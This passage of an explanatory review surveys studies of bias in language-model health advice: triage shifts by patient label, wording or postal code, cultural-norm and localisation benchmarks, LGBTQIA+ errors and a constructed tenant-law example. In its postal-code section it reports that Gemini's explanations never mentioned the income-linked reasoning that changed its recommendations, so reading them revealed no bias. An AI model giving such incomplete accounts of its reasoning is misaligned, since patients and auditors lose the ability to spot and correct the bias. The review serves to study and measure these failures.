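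Even questionnaire scores can depend on the language researchers use. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) gave stigma questionnaires to GPT-4o and Qwen3 in English and Chinese. GPT-4o's score for perceived stigma about depression was 2.21 in English and 2.73 in Chinese. Perceived stigma concerns what other people think, so the difference may partly reflect a belief about Chinese society. On a measure of personal stigma towards mental illness, GPT-4o's scores were almost the same, at 4.39 and 4.44. Qwen3 also tended to score higher in Chinese, but its scores on one measure were identical.

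Models sometimes show stigma even when a question is direct. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) gave models short descriptions of people with schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked questions such as whether the person was likely to be violent. The answers showed stigma, and newer and larger models showed about as much as older and smaller ones. Training that makes models cautious about race may therefore do little to reduce stigma toward other groups, even when the prompt states their condition.

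### Tests of identity and tests of circumstance

These experiments mostly vary who a person is, and the correct answer usually stays the same. So, like name audits, they can't detect when a model ignores a circumstance that should change its answer. The benchmark by Vedula and colleagues does include homelessness as a cue that someone is poor, but only as a fact that shouldn't decide the answer.

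The method of Shafiei and colleagues would also work for people's circumstances. One version of the insulin question could state that the woman lives in her car, and another could only hint at it. The difference between the answers would measure how much useful advice people lose when they don't state their situation.

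## Clinical tests in which only the patient's background or wording changes

If the woman with the insulin goes to an emergency department with chest pain, where she sleeps doesn't affect how soon she needs a heart tracing. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is therefore well suited to should-stay pairs that differ only in the patient's housing, income or way of writing. If a model's decision changes, the direction of the change also matters, because a model can harm patients by withholding care or by recommending care they don't need.

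### Labels for income, housing and identity

The best-known of these tests appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income ones. Income doesn't determine whether a patient needs a scan, so either the poorer patients got too little testing or the richer ones got too much.

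Many of the other shifts were towards more care, and their size depended heavily on the question. The study's first version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives effect sizes for 500 cases and 23 groups. On a scale from 0 (not urgent) to 1 (urgent), the nine models together rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients 0.015 to 0.018 higher than the same patients without a label, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Recommendations for mental health assessments changed far more; GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend one when the patient was homeless.

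The evidence on triage is weak for individual models. Omar and colleagues name three significant differences, in two of the nine models, out of 207 comparisons between a group and the unlabelled control. Even if the labels had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce about ten by chance. However, their test treated the matched versions as unrelated patients, which made it less sensitive, so it could have missed a small effect.

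Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives a more striking figure from the published version, in which models recommended mental health assessments for some groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. The figure compares models with physicians, so it includes any general tendency of the models to recommend too many assessments. Suppose physicians would assess 10% of patients, and a model recommends assessment for 40% of unlabelled patients and 65% of those labelled transgender. The model's rate for transgender patients is 6.5 times the physicians' rate, but the label accounts for only the rise from 40% to 65%.

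Some differences in a patient's background can justify a different recommendation. Homeless patients, for example, had the largest increase in recommendations for hospital admission, and a doctor might reasonably admit someone who has nowhere to recover.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases that physicians had checked. They found that GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures.

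The effect of a label can reverse from one symptom to another. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness, each presented once without a label and once with each of 33 labels. Labeling the patient as homeless lowered the rate of mental health referrals by 7.7 percentage points, and labeling the patient as low-income raised the rate of brain scans by 4.0 points. Differences were largest when the diagnosis was ambiguous and shrank when the case included clearer clinical details. A developer can't remove the bias by applying a fixed correction for each group, because the right correction for chest pain might make the advice on dizziness worse.

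Race had a more consistent effect in *Disparity Laundering*, an October 2026 study of models that work in teams. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), the researchers combined five open models with four ways of organising the discussion to make 20 teams, then gave them cases based on 120 real emergency visits. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated patients as more urgent when the case described them as Black, and the other three runs showed no difference. These counts don't measure the size of the effect.

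Human triage tends to err the other way, so the models can't simply be copying it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites evidence that staff are 41% more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black men's cases than of White women's. The models may have learned from text about health disparities that such patients need extra care, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

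### Messages with typos, hedging or strong emotion

How patients write can also affect the advice they get. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patient messages from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit. After excluding cases in which gender mattered medically, they added typos or extra spaces, made the tone more hesitant or more colourful, and swapped or removed words that revealed the patient's gender. They then asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether the patient should manage the problem at home, needed a visit, or needed a resource such as a lab test.

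All the changes affected the advice about managing at home. The table shows some of the increases over the original messages, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care | Errors from less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

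Extra spaces changed the advice by a similar amount, 6.4 points, and led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The effects of tone are the hardest to interpret. Llama 3 8B may have changed the messages' meaning when it rewrote their tone, and a patient who sounds hesitant may really be less sure of the symptom. Fixed rules added the typos and extra spaces without changing the symptoms described, so these edits give clearer evidence that models react to irrelevant details. But they only roughly imitate real writing, because someone with limited English makes different mistakes from a program that inserts typos at random.

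Researchers need to ask doctors whether a rewrite changes the correct answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of five models with 7,356 judgments they collected from ten physicians. Three physicians judged each original case, and the majority view counted as correct. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time. If each physician's own vote counted towards the majority, the 90.5% figure would mean that the three physicians disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions, so many of the answers treated as correct would be debatable.

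GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's language was more colourful, and Qwen2.5 32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, was the most stable and never lost more than 3.6 points. But it had the lowest accuracy on the original, neatly written cases, so a hospital that chose a model by that measure would have passed it over.

Because the rewrites might still have changed some cases in ways that matter medically, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged across four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.0 for Qwen. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases by the stability of their own majority favours them in this comparison. The models' losses are still good evidence of instability.

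In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse. Altered messages led to less care in the 2025 study, but both findings can hold because an unstable model can make both errors. Suppose 10 of 100 patients need a visit and a model's answers are correct for all 100. If new wording reverses the answers for a random 10 of the 100, then on average nine patients get a visit they don't need and one misses a visit they do need. The one missed visit may still do more harm than the nine unnecessary ones.

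The balance between unnecessary care and withheld care also varies by model. When asked about managing at home, Qwen recommended less unnecessary care than several other models but withheld more necessary care after some rewrites. Neither study tested any of today's strongest models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### Notes that cast doubt on the patient

A clinician's note can report that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting" on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether this difference in wording affects nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then substituted up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, keeping the vital signs and lab results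 the same. They also made 128 versions of each note with different names, ages and other demographic details.

The models chose among four treatments. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from the non-opioid ketorolac to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone. The least intensive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 each, and the most intensive 100.

All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising phrases. A single sentence could change decisions, and more phrases had a larger effect. Stigma also affects the stories models write about people with illnesses, but in clinical decisions it can deprive a patient of pain relief. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the effect somewhat, and having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

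A lower score isn't automatically a mistake, because the most intensive treatment isn't always the best. Some pairs also differ in more than tone. One stigmatising note describes a sickle cell patient as "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor to the emergency department. In the neutral version, he has eight to ten pain crises a year, which usually require opioids. This gives a medical reason for the visits and the drugs, so a model could reasonably respond to the two notes differently.

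In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues judge models' triage choices by what happened to real patients. The researchers took records from two US hospitals and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Three open models had to choose which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. With neutral records, all three did well above chance. The researchers then added details such as psychiatric history, substance use or frequent emergency visits.

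Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the results of 221,556 comparisons, each between a patient who later deteriorated and one who didn't. Describing the patient who deteriorated as a frequent emergency visitor turned the model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates, so a typical model may do better. Stigmatising wording was always more harmful than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

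Changing the wording sometimes changes the facts too. The neutral phrase "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, while its stigmatising counterpart describes someone who used heroin that day. A doctor would want to know which is true. The patients' outcomes also don't settle whether the added details are irrelevant. If the researchers invented a history of frequent visits for a patient, that patient's outcome can't show whether a real history would have predicted anything. To find out, the researchers would need to compare real frequent visitors with other patients who seemed equally ill.

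Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This need not contradict *Disparity Laundering*, because the two studies measure different effects. If a model treats a case as more urgent when the patient is described as Black, adding that label to the patient who later deteriorates makes the model more likely to choose correctly. A test that counts only harmful shifts would miss this effect, even though the added urgency could move another patient down the queue.

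### A postal code and nothing else

Most of these tests state the patient's background, but *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) also tested whether a model would infer it from a postal code. The patient always had the same symptoms: two weeks of headache that painkillers didn't relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. Together they suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent examination. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini each had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

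When the patient stated their insurance, work or housing, all three models tended to recommend the ER more often to poorer patients. Gemini recommended it in 23% of answers to someone from one of the city's nicer areas and 73% of answers to someone in public housing, even though it rated the symptoms about equally severe every time, between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Claude's rate ranged from 63% for patients with private insurance to 100% for those without insurance, and GPT's ranged from 87% to 100%. Each rate comes from only 30 answers.

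Wong then gave only a postal code along with the symptoms. Gemini answered 150 times for each code:

| City | Income ratio, richer to poorer area | ER, richer area | ER, poorer area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6.6 | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 pp |
| Houston | 5.8 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 pp |
| Bay Area | 4.6 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 pp |
| Chicago | 3.7 | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 pp |
| Philadelphia | 3.2 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 pp |
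| Washington, DC | 2.4 | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 pp |

The overall gap was 11.4 percentage points. The probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone (the p-value) was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. This is strong evidence that Gemini responds differently to these 12 codes, but weaker evidence about rich and poor areas in general, because there are only six pairs, and chance alone would make all six differ in the same direction about 3% of the time.

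Income may not be the whole explanation. The gap doesn't grow steadily with the income ratio, and Gemini recommended the ER slightly more often for the richer Philadelphia code than for the poorer Bay Area one. Wong acknowledges that the areas' racial make-up or population density could contribute.

None of 2,100 explanations that Gemini gave for patients with a postal code mentioned income, cost or place. They repeated the same clinical warning signs whichever option the model recommended. Reading the explanations would have revealed no bias, so an audit has to compare the recommendations.

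Claude and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable postal-code effect, with gaps of −0.1 and 2.0 points. Wong concludes that they don't infer wealth from a postal code, but their answers may have been too uniform to reveal an effect. With 480 answers per income level, GPT's 2.0-point gap gives the reported p-value of 0.03 only if the model recommended the ER about 98% of the time (or about 2%, which its other answers make implausible). Claude's figures imply that nearly all its answers were the same.

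The same odds ratio produces a smaller gap in percentage points when rates are close to 100%. Gemini's odds of recommending the ER were about 1.7 times as high for poorer areas. At rates near 97%, that ratio would be a gap of only 1.4 points (96.6% versus 98.0%), smaller than GPT's. However, a postal code in a rich area could have lowered Claude's rate, as private insurance did, and it apparently didn't. The results are therefore some evidence that Claude infers less from a postal code, but a fair comparison would need symptoms for which all three models recommend the ER only some of the time.

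The study used a single set of symptoms, and the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed for chest pain or a psychiatric crisis. Wong learned nothing about bias from a pilot with abdominal pain because the models sent every patient to the ER.

### When poverty might justify the emergency room

Sending poorer patients to the ER more often may be good advice. US emergency departments have a legal duty to treat people regardless of their ability to pay, while an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist's appointment, which would make advice to see a neurologist next week useless. On this view, insurance doesn't change how dangerous the symptoms are, but it can change where the patient should go, so the two versions of the case don't have to get the same answer.

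Wong takes this objection seriously and claims only that the models are inconsistent, not that the ER is the wrong choice. One reply is that a postal code describes an area, not a person, so someone in the South Bronx may have good insurance and a doctor who can see them tomorrow. This is a good argument against relying on postal codes, but it doesn't apply to a patient who writes that she is uninsured.

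Wong also objects that the models adjust their advice without saying so. A doctor who sends a patient to the ER because she has no regular physician can tell her that, and the patient can correct the doctor if the assumption is wrong. Gemini's explanations left out this reasoning, so a patient couldn't correct it. This is a real fault, though a model could fix it by stating its reason without changing its recommendation. Wong adds that the patient asked about her symptoms and didn't ask for a judgment about her means. That seems less persuasive, since someone who asks for medical advice presumably wants advice she can follow.

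Wong's best reply is that everyone with these symptoms needs urgent examination. Gemini recommended the ER only 58% to 72% of the time for patients in the richer areas, and good access to doctors doesn't make raised pressure in the skull safe. If the ER is right for every patient, Gemini's error is recommending it too rarely for richer patients, not too often for poorer ones. But Wong acknowledges that the study doesn't establish which recommendation is correct. A same-day appointment might be adequate, and the option "Doctor appointment" doesn't specify how soon the patient would be seen.

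A model could avoid guessing by telling every patient to have the symptoms examined today, and to go to the ER if no doctor can see them today. This advice is the same for every postal code and still works for someone without insurance.

Wong instructed the models to ignore the patient's job, insurance and address, and to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. This cut Gemini's postal-code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although the gap widened in the Bay Area. It also removed Claude's 37-point spread between stated backgrounds. The second half of the instruction may explain much of this, because a model that judges by the worst plausible cause will recommend the ER for nearly everyone. That would remove the difference between rich and poor patients but cause more unnecessary visits.

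Wong points out that the expense of unnecessary ER visits falls hardest on the poorer patients whom the models send there. Unneeded mental health assessments can take time away from the complaint that brought the patient in. Some over-referral is probably justified for a headache that could signal dangerous pressure in the skull, but recommending a mental health assessment because a patient is transgender is harder to defend.

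## Clinical tests in which circumstances should change the advice

Most of the triage tests looked for changes in advice that shouldn't happen. Catching advice that ignores a patient's circumstances requires pairs of cases in which different circumstances should lead to different advice. These pairs are harder to write because someone has to decide the right advice for each version, and doctors in different places may disagree.

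### Contextual errors and context switching

A contextual error is plausible advice that doesn't fit the patient's situation. The term comes from research on human doctors, including experiments in which actors posed as patients. Li, Reis, Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School and colleagues apply it to medical AI in *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025). They published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

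One example concerns medical specialties. A patient with both nerve and lung symptoms sees a neurologist and a lung specialist. Each looks for a disease of one organ, so neither considers a single rare disease that would explain all the symptoms. Another example concerns place. The World Health Organization recommends the drug isoniazid to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV where tuberculosis is common, but the best time to start depends on local drug resistance and on whether patients can keep taking it. A third concerns the patient's resources. A patient who never saw the cancer specialist her doctor referred her to arrives at the emergency department with severe symptoms. Reminding her to book an appointment is useless if she lives far away, has no childcare or can't take time off work.

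The proposed remedy is context switching, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, place or patient as it answers, without retraining. Li and colleagues describe this as applying existing knowledge flexibly. Models often failed to do this when they recognized a user's country but chose the wrong unit. Li and colleagues argue that the alternatives don't scale, because fine-tuning needs data for every setting and looking up documents works only if suitable documents exist, which is least likely for marginalized groups.

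The paper argues for a context-switching model, but the group didn't build or test one, so the paper gives no evidence that it would work. Its third example also shows how hard the problem is. For the patient who can't reach a cancer specialist, the paper suggests a chatbot that monitors her symptoms at home and reports to her medical team. That might help, but a chatbot can't perform a biopsy. A ride to the clinic or an evening appointment would address what keeps her from seeing the specialist.

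### Cultural norms that a patient only hints at

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested a form of context switching, namely whether models adapt health advice to cultural norms that a user has revealed only in earlier conversations. They took norms and the values behind them from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). They then invented ten people per culture and randomly chose which values each person held.

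A person's position on a norm is the average of the values behind it, where each value counts as +1 if the person holds it and −1 if not. The person follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions rests on respect for authority and politeness. Someone who holds both values follows the norm, someone who holds neither avoids it, and the benchmark doesn't score the norm for someone who holds only one.

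Each person has 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, none of which names their culture. The person may directly mention practices such as deferring to elders, but some norms show only in their style, such as a reluctance to discuss certain topics. The model then answers 52 questions from real health forums for each of the 60 people, for a total of 3,120 interactions. GPT-5.2 writes a checklist of how a good reply would suit each person, then checks how many items each reply meets. The follow rate covers norms the person follows, and the avoid rate covers those they avoid. For example, a reply to someone who fasts during Ramadan might suggest taking their medicine in the evening, while a reply to someone who doesn't fast shouldn't assume that they do.

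Each cell in the table gives the follow rate, then the avoid rate, in per cent:

| Model | Question only | With earlier conversations | Told to look for cultural cues | Norms stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 / 47.3 | 6.5 / 51.7 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 22.2 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 / 38.2 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 |
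| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.8 / 39.7 | 2.6 / 37.9 | 3.8 / 39.0 | 14.5 / 25.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.4 / 28.6 | 6.2 / 43.7 | 6.4 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Qwen's lowest scores mostly reflect missing answers, since it often produced long reasoning and then no reply.

When given the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 51.7% on norms that people avoid and only 6.5% on norms that they follow. The higher score is weak evidence that the model respects people who reject a tradition, because it scored 47.3% on avoidance when it knew nothing about the person. A generic reply doesn't mention fasting, so it already suits someone who doesn't fast. The conversations added only 4.4 percentage points to the avoid rate and 3.0 to the follow rate. Most of the gap therefore exists because the generic answer already meets the needs of people who avoid these norms. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly attribute the gap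 to a Western default.

Stating the norms outright raised GPT-5.2's follow rate to 22.2%, so some of the failure came from missing the hints, but most of it remained. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, stating the norms also lowered the avoid rate to more than 10 points below its level with no information. This may be because naming a norm leads a model to apply it even to someone who rejects it.

A test that rewarded only the follow rate would encourage stereotyping. A model could see the word "halal", guess that the user is Afghan and apply every norm in the Afghan profile, including letting a male relative make medical decisions. It would get a perfect follow rate. The benchmark's combined score guards against this by using the harmonic mean:

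combined score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

The combined score is zero if either rate is zero. For GPT-5.2 with earlier conversations, it is 11.5%, while the ordinary average of the two rates is 29.1%. A stricter test would use the same question for two people from one culture who differ on a single norm, and give credit only if both replies were right.

Advice also shouldn't simply accommodate every norm. The Chinese profile includes stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms fade, and the Burmese one includes putting off care until an emergency. A good doctor would take these habits into account by explaining why they are risky. Whether the benchmark rewards such an explanation depends on how GPT-5.2 worded the checklist.

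The absolute scores are less reliable than the changes between conditions. Two people who judged 50 replies agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2's judgments matched theirs 64% and 62% of the time. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and was itself tested. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to over 90% of the norms, but a reply about a rash that also covered diet, family and modesty would be tiresome to read. Scores from experienced clinicians on the same questions would show how many checklist items a good reply can reasonably meet.

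### Answers written for another health system

The answer key of a medical test can itself contain contextual errors. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, examined whether HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, would work in Japan. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort both the conversations and the criteria:

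| Fit with Japan | Conversations | Scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they are | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Usable with changes | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Not usable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

People in Japan and the United States ask similar questions, but a good answer often depends on local hotlines, approved drugs or prescription laws. If a scoring criterion requires 911, a reply that gives a Japanese patient Japan's ambulance number, 119, could lose points, and a model would score higher by giving American advice.

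The 39.1% figure probably makes the problem look larger than it is. The counts for criteria add up to 5,000, one per conversation, so they seem to describe each conversation's whole list of criteria. If every list had ten criteria and 9% of individual criteria needed changes, about 61% of the lists would contain at least one that did. Japanese doctors would also need to check the sorting, since a model did it.

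GPT-4.1 scored 0.479 on the original benchmark and 0.446 on a Japanese translation, with the largest drop in questions on global health. The grader applied the English criteria to the Japanese replies, so it may have marked down some replies that were right for Japan. Language may explain some of the drop too, because *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) found significant differences in medical performance across 20 languages.

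Another approach is to collect questions locally. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,275 questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries, mostly in Africa, and tested 30 models that are now old. GPT-4o did best on the multiple-choice questions from medical experts, with 79%. On these questions, GPT-4o scored 8.9 points lower than it did on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower than it did on the US questions.

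The drop in scores between the two exams is weak evidence that the models lacked local knowledge, because one exam may be harder. Models even did better on questions that mentioned African places, perhaps because trainees wrote most of those questions. The kinds of error are more informative. Smaller models had particular trouble choosing the "most likely" next step in treatment or the "most common" diagnosis, which depend on the diseases and treatments found in a region. Models were also weaker in paediatrics, infectious diseases and obstetrics, which matter greatly in poorer countries, than in specialties such as rheumatology. A matched pair of questions could describe the same fever in Kampala and in Chicago and ask for the most likely cause.

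Despite these weaknesses, patients might not be better off without the models. When raters compared answers to consumers' questions without knowing who wrote them, they preferred the models' answers to doctors' answers, which were shorter and left out more.

*IyàwóBench* (2026) is closer to everyday care than earlier tests. It covers fever in Nigerian primary care, where community health workers make most referral decisions. It cites an evaluation of an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which 7.8% of the tool's recommendations for managing patients were actively harmful. That rate is worrying, but judging the tool would also require knowing how often staff make harmful recommendations without it.

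Training on local material can help. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health for use in Nigeria. Its overall ratings rose by 4.9%, but they warn that poor data can make a model worse.

Doctors may also overlook practical problems that patients would notice. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), civil society groups helped plan a health chatbot test, and paid workers wrote questions and judged the replies from their own experience. Someone who has no refrigerator would probably notice the fault in the insulin advice but might not know whether a dose was safe.

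### When identity changes the care a patient needs

Sexual orientation and gender identity are irrelevant to a cold but can matter for fertility or sexual health. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) therefore consulted specialists and wrote both kinds of case for *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. They gave 38 prompts to four models from May 2024, and medically trained reviewers judged the replies.

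Reviewers found 43% to 62% of replies inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't, depending on the model. These rates were similar, but the kinds of errors differed. Prompts that didn't mention an identity mostly led to mistakes about clinical guidelines, while those that did also led to advice that made no sense for the patient.

Gemini 1.5 Flash told a trans man that testosterone would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm first. A trans man doesn't produce sperm, so the relevant option is freezing eggs. The model seems to have given the usual answer about testosterone and male fertility without accounting for what "trans man" implied about the patient's body. Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite error in a case of a runny nose and cough, when it suggested considering COVID-19 "especially given the patient's history of multiple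 male sexual partners".

No model suggested doxycycline for a man with male and female partners who had had sex without a condom. Doxycycline is an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections when taken after sex. The models may have lacked this knowledge rather than failed to apply it, since the US guideline the study cites dates from 2024.

A patient's identity sometimes changes what a doctor should ask. Low mood, weight gain and low libido can indicate depression or an underactive thyroid, and an asexual patient can have either. But low libido may be normal for that patient, so the doctor should first find out whether it bothers them. The models tended to treat the low libido as a symptom.

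The study is more useful as a collection of errors than as a measure of how often they occur, because it ran each prompt only once and the reviewers had to judge subjectively what was appropriate.

### Rural patients and practical help

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, combined a detail that should matter with one that shouldn't. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write a care plan for a five-year-old boy with poorly controlled asthma. His address was either in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, or in Indianola, a small town in rural Mississippi. His name was either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington. Each combination produced 140 plans:

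| Patient | Mentions travel or distance | Recommends someone to help arrange care | Financial terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 67.9% | 27.9% | 2.00 |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 67.1% | 45.7% | 2.94 |
| Liam, Indianola | 99.3% | 70.7% | 4.73 |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 100.0% | 77.9% | 5.54 |

The models' plans clearly changed with the address, and much of this is appropriate because a family in Indianola has further to travel. The name is harder to defend as a reason for different plans. In Palo Alto, DeShawn's plans were 18 percentage points more likely than Liam's to recommend a social worker or similar help, although the two boys had the same illness and address.

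Liu and colleagues also counted the kinds of practical help with barriers to care, such as transport or insurance advice, that appeared before any medical treatment. They found none in 83.4% of the plans, and rural plans were not significantly better. The prompt probably caused much of this result, which they interpret as a failure to prioritize access. The prompt required four headings in a fixed order, with "Specific Treatment Plan" third and "Environmental and Social Interventions" last, so a model that followed the instructions would put most practical help after the treatment.

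A more useful measure would be whether the family could carry out the plan. Every plan named a leading hospital or specialist centre first, but the scores don't show how far it was from Indianola or whether it would accept the family's insurance.

### Facts the patient leaves out

A model can't adapt its advice to circumstances it has no information about. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice using questions that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the advice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Without information about the user, o3 rated the health advice about 5, or "safe". When given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a chronic illness, a low income and little support, it rated the same advice about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

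This result is better evidence about safety tests than about the models' reasoning, because only the judge knew who the user was. The researchers then included as many as five facts about the user in the question. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The models may not have used the facts properly, or they may have needed others from the 14-item profile. Giving a model the whole profile would help to separate these explanations. The researchers didn't check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so it is more certain that the rating dropped than by exactly how much.

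People said they would mention almost the same facts that professionals considered most relevant. For health questions, the five facts people listed and the five professionals listed had 4.5 in common on average. If people do mention these facts in practice, asking them to volunteer better information won't solve much, and a model would do better to ask its own question.

### The gap in research on homelessness

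There appears to be no published test of whether a model correctly adapts medical advice when a patient is homeless. *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* trained models to find mentions of homelessness in clinical notes, and *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) used health records to predict who would lose their home. Both methods could help a clinic offer support, but neither paper measures the quality of the advice that follows.

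Other studies include homelessness only as a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients with digestive complaints. For Black homeless patients, the odds were 1.63 times those of the control group.

The available evidence on Indigenous patients also doesn't show whether models adapt their advice correctly. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, found that models gave Indigenous and intersex patients more complex and less readable advice. Such advice could be harder to follow, but its readability doesn't show whether it suits the services available where a patient lives. None of these studies tests whether models adapt treatment to a disability or to a migrant's legal right to care, either.

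## Legal tasks: people without lawyers and facts that standard questions leave out

The answer to a legal question usually depends on the person's location and legal status, the deadlines that apply and the stage of the dispute. A tenant's rights, for example, can differ from one state to the next. People without a lawyer often leave these facts out because they don't know they matter, so a model has to ask for them or assume them.

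### A tenant without a written lease

In a constructed example, a man rents a room, pays cash every Friday and has never signed anything. In January the heating fails. He complains twice, and the landlord texts him to get out by Sunday. He tells a chatbot about the cold and the rude text, and asks what he can do. The chatbot gives him five pieces of clear, calm advice, and each one depends on something he never mentioned:

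| Advice | Unstated assumption | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the repairs clause in your lease | He has a written lease | He may conclude that he has no rights, though in many places an oral agreement creates a tenancy |
| Your landlord must give 30 days' notice | He pays monthly, in a place with a 30-day rule | He pays weekly, so the notice period may be shorter |
| Withhold rent until the heating works | Local law allows this, and he can prove his past payments | The landlord may be able to evict him for non-payment, and he has no receipts |
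| Only a court can evict you | He is a tenant, not a lodger | If he shares the landlord's home in England, the landlord can usually evict him without going to court |
| Wait for the court papers | None have arrived | He may have mistaken them for another letter from the landlord and be about to miss a deadline |

A lawyer would ask where he lives, whether the landlord lives there too, how often he pays and whether he has received any papers. He could easily answer these questions, but he wouldn't think to mention the cash payments because he sees the cold as the problem.

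### Which country's law a model assumes

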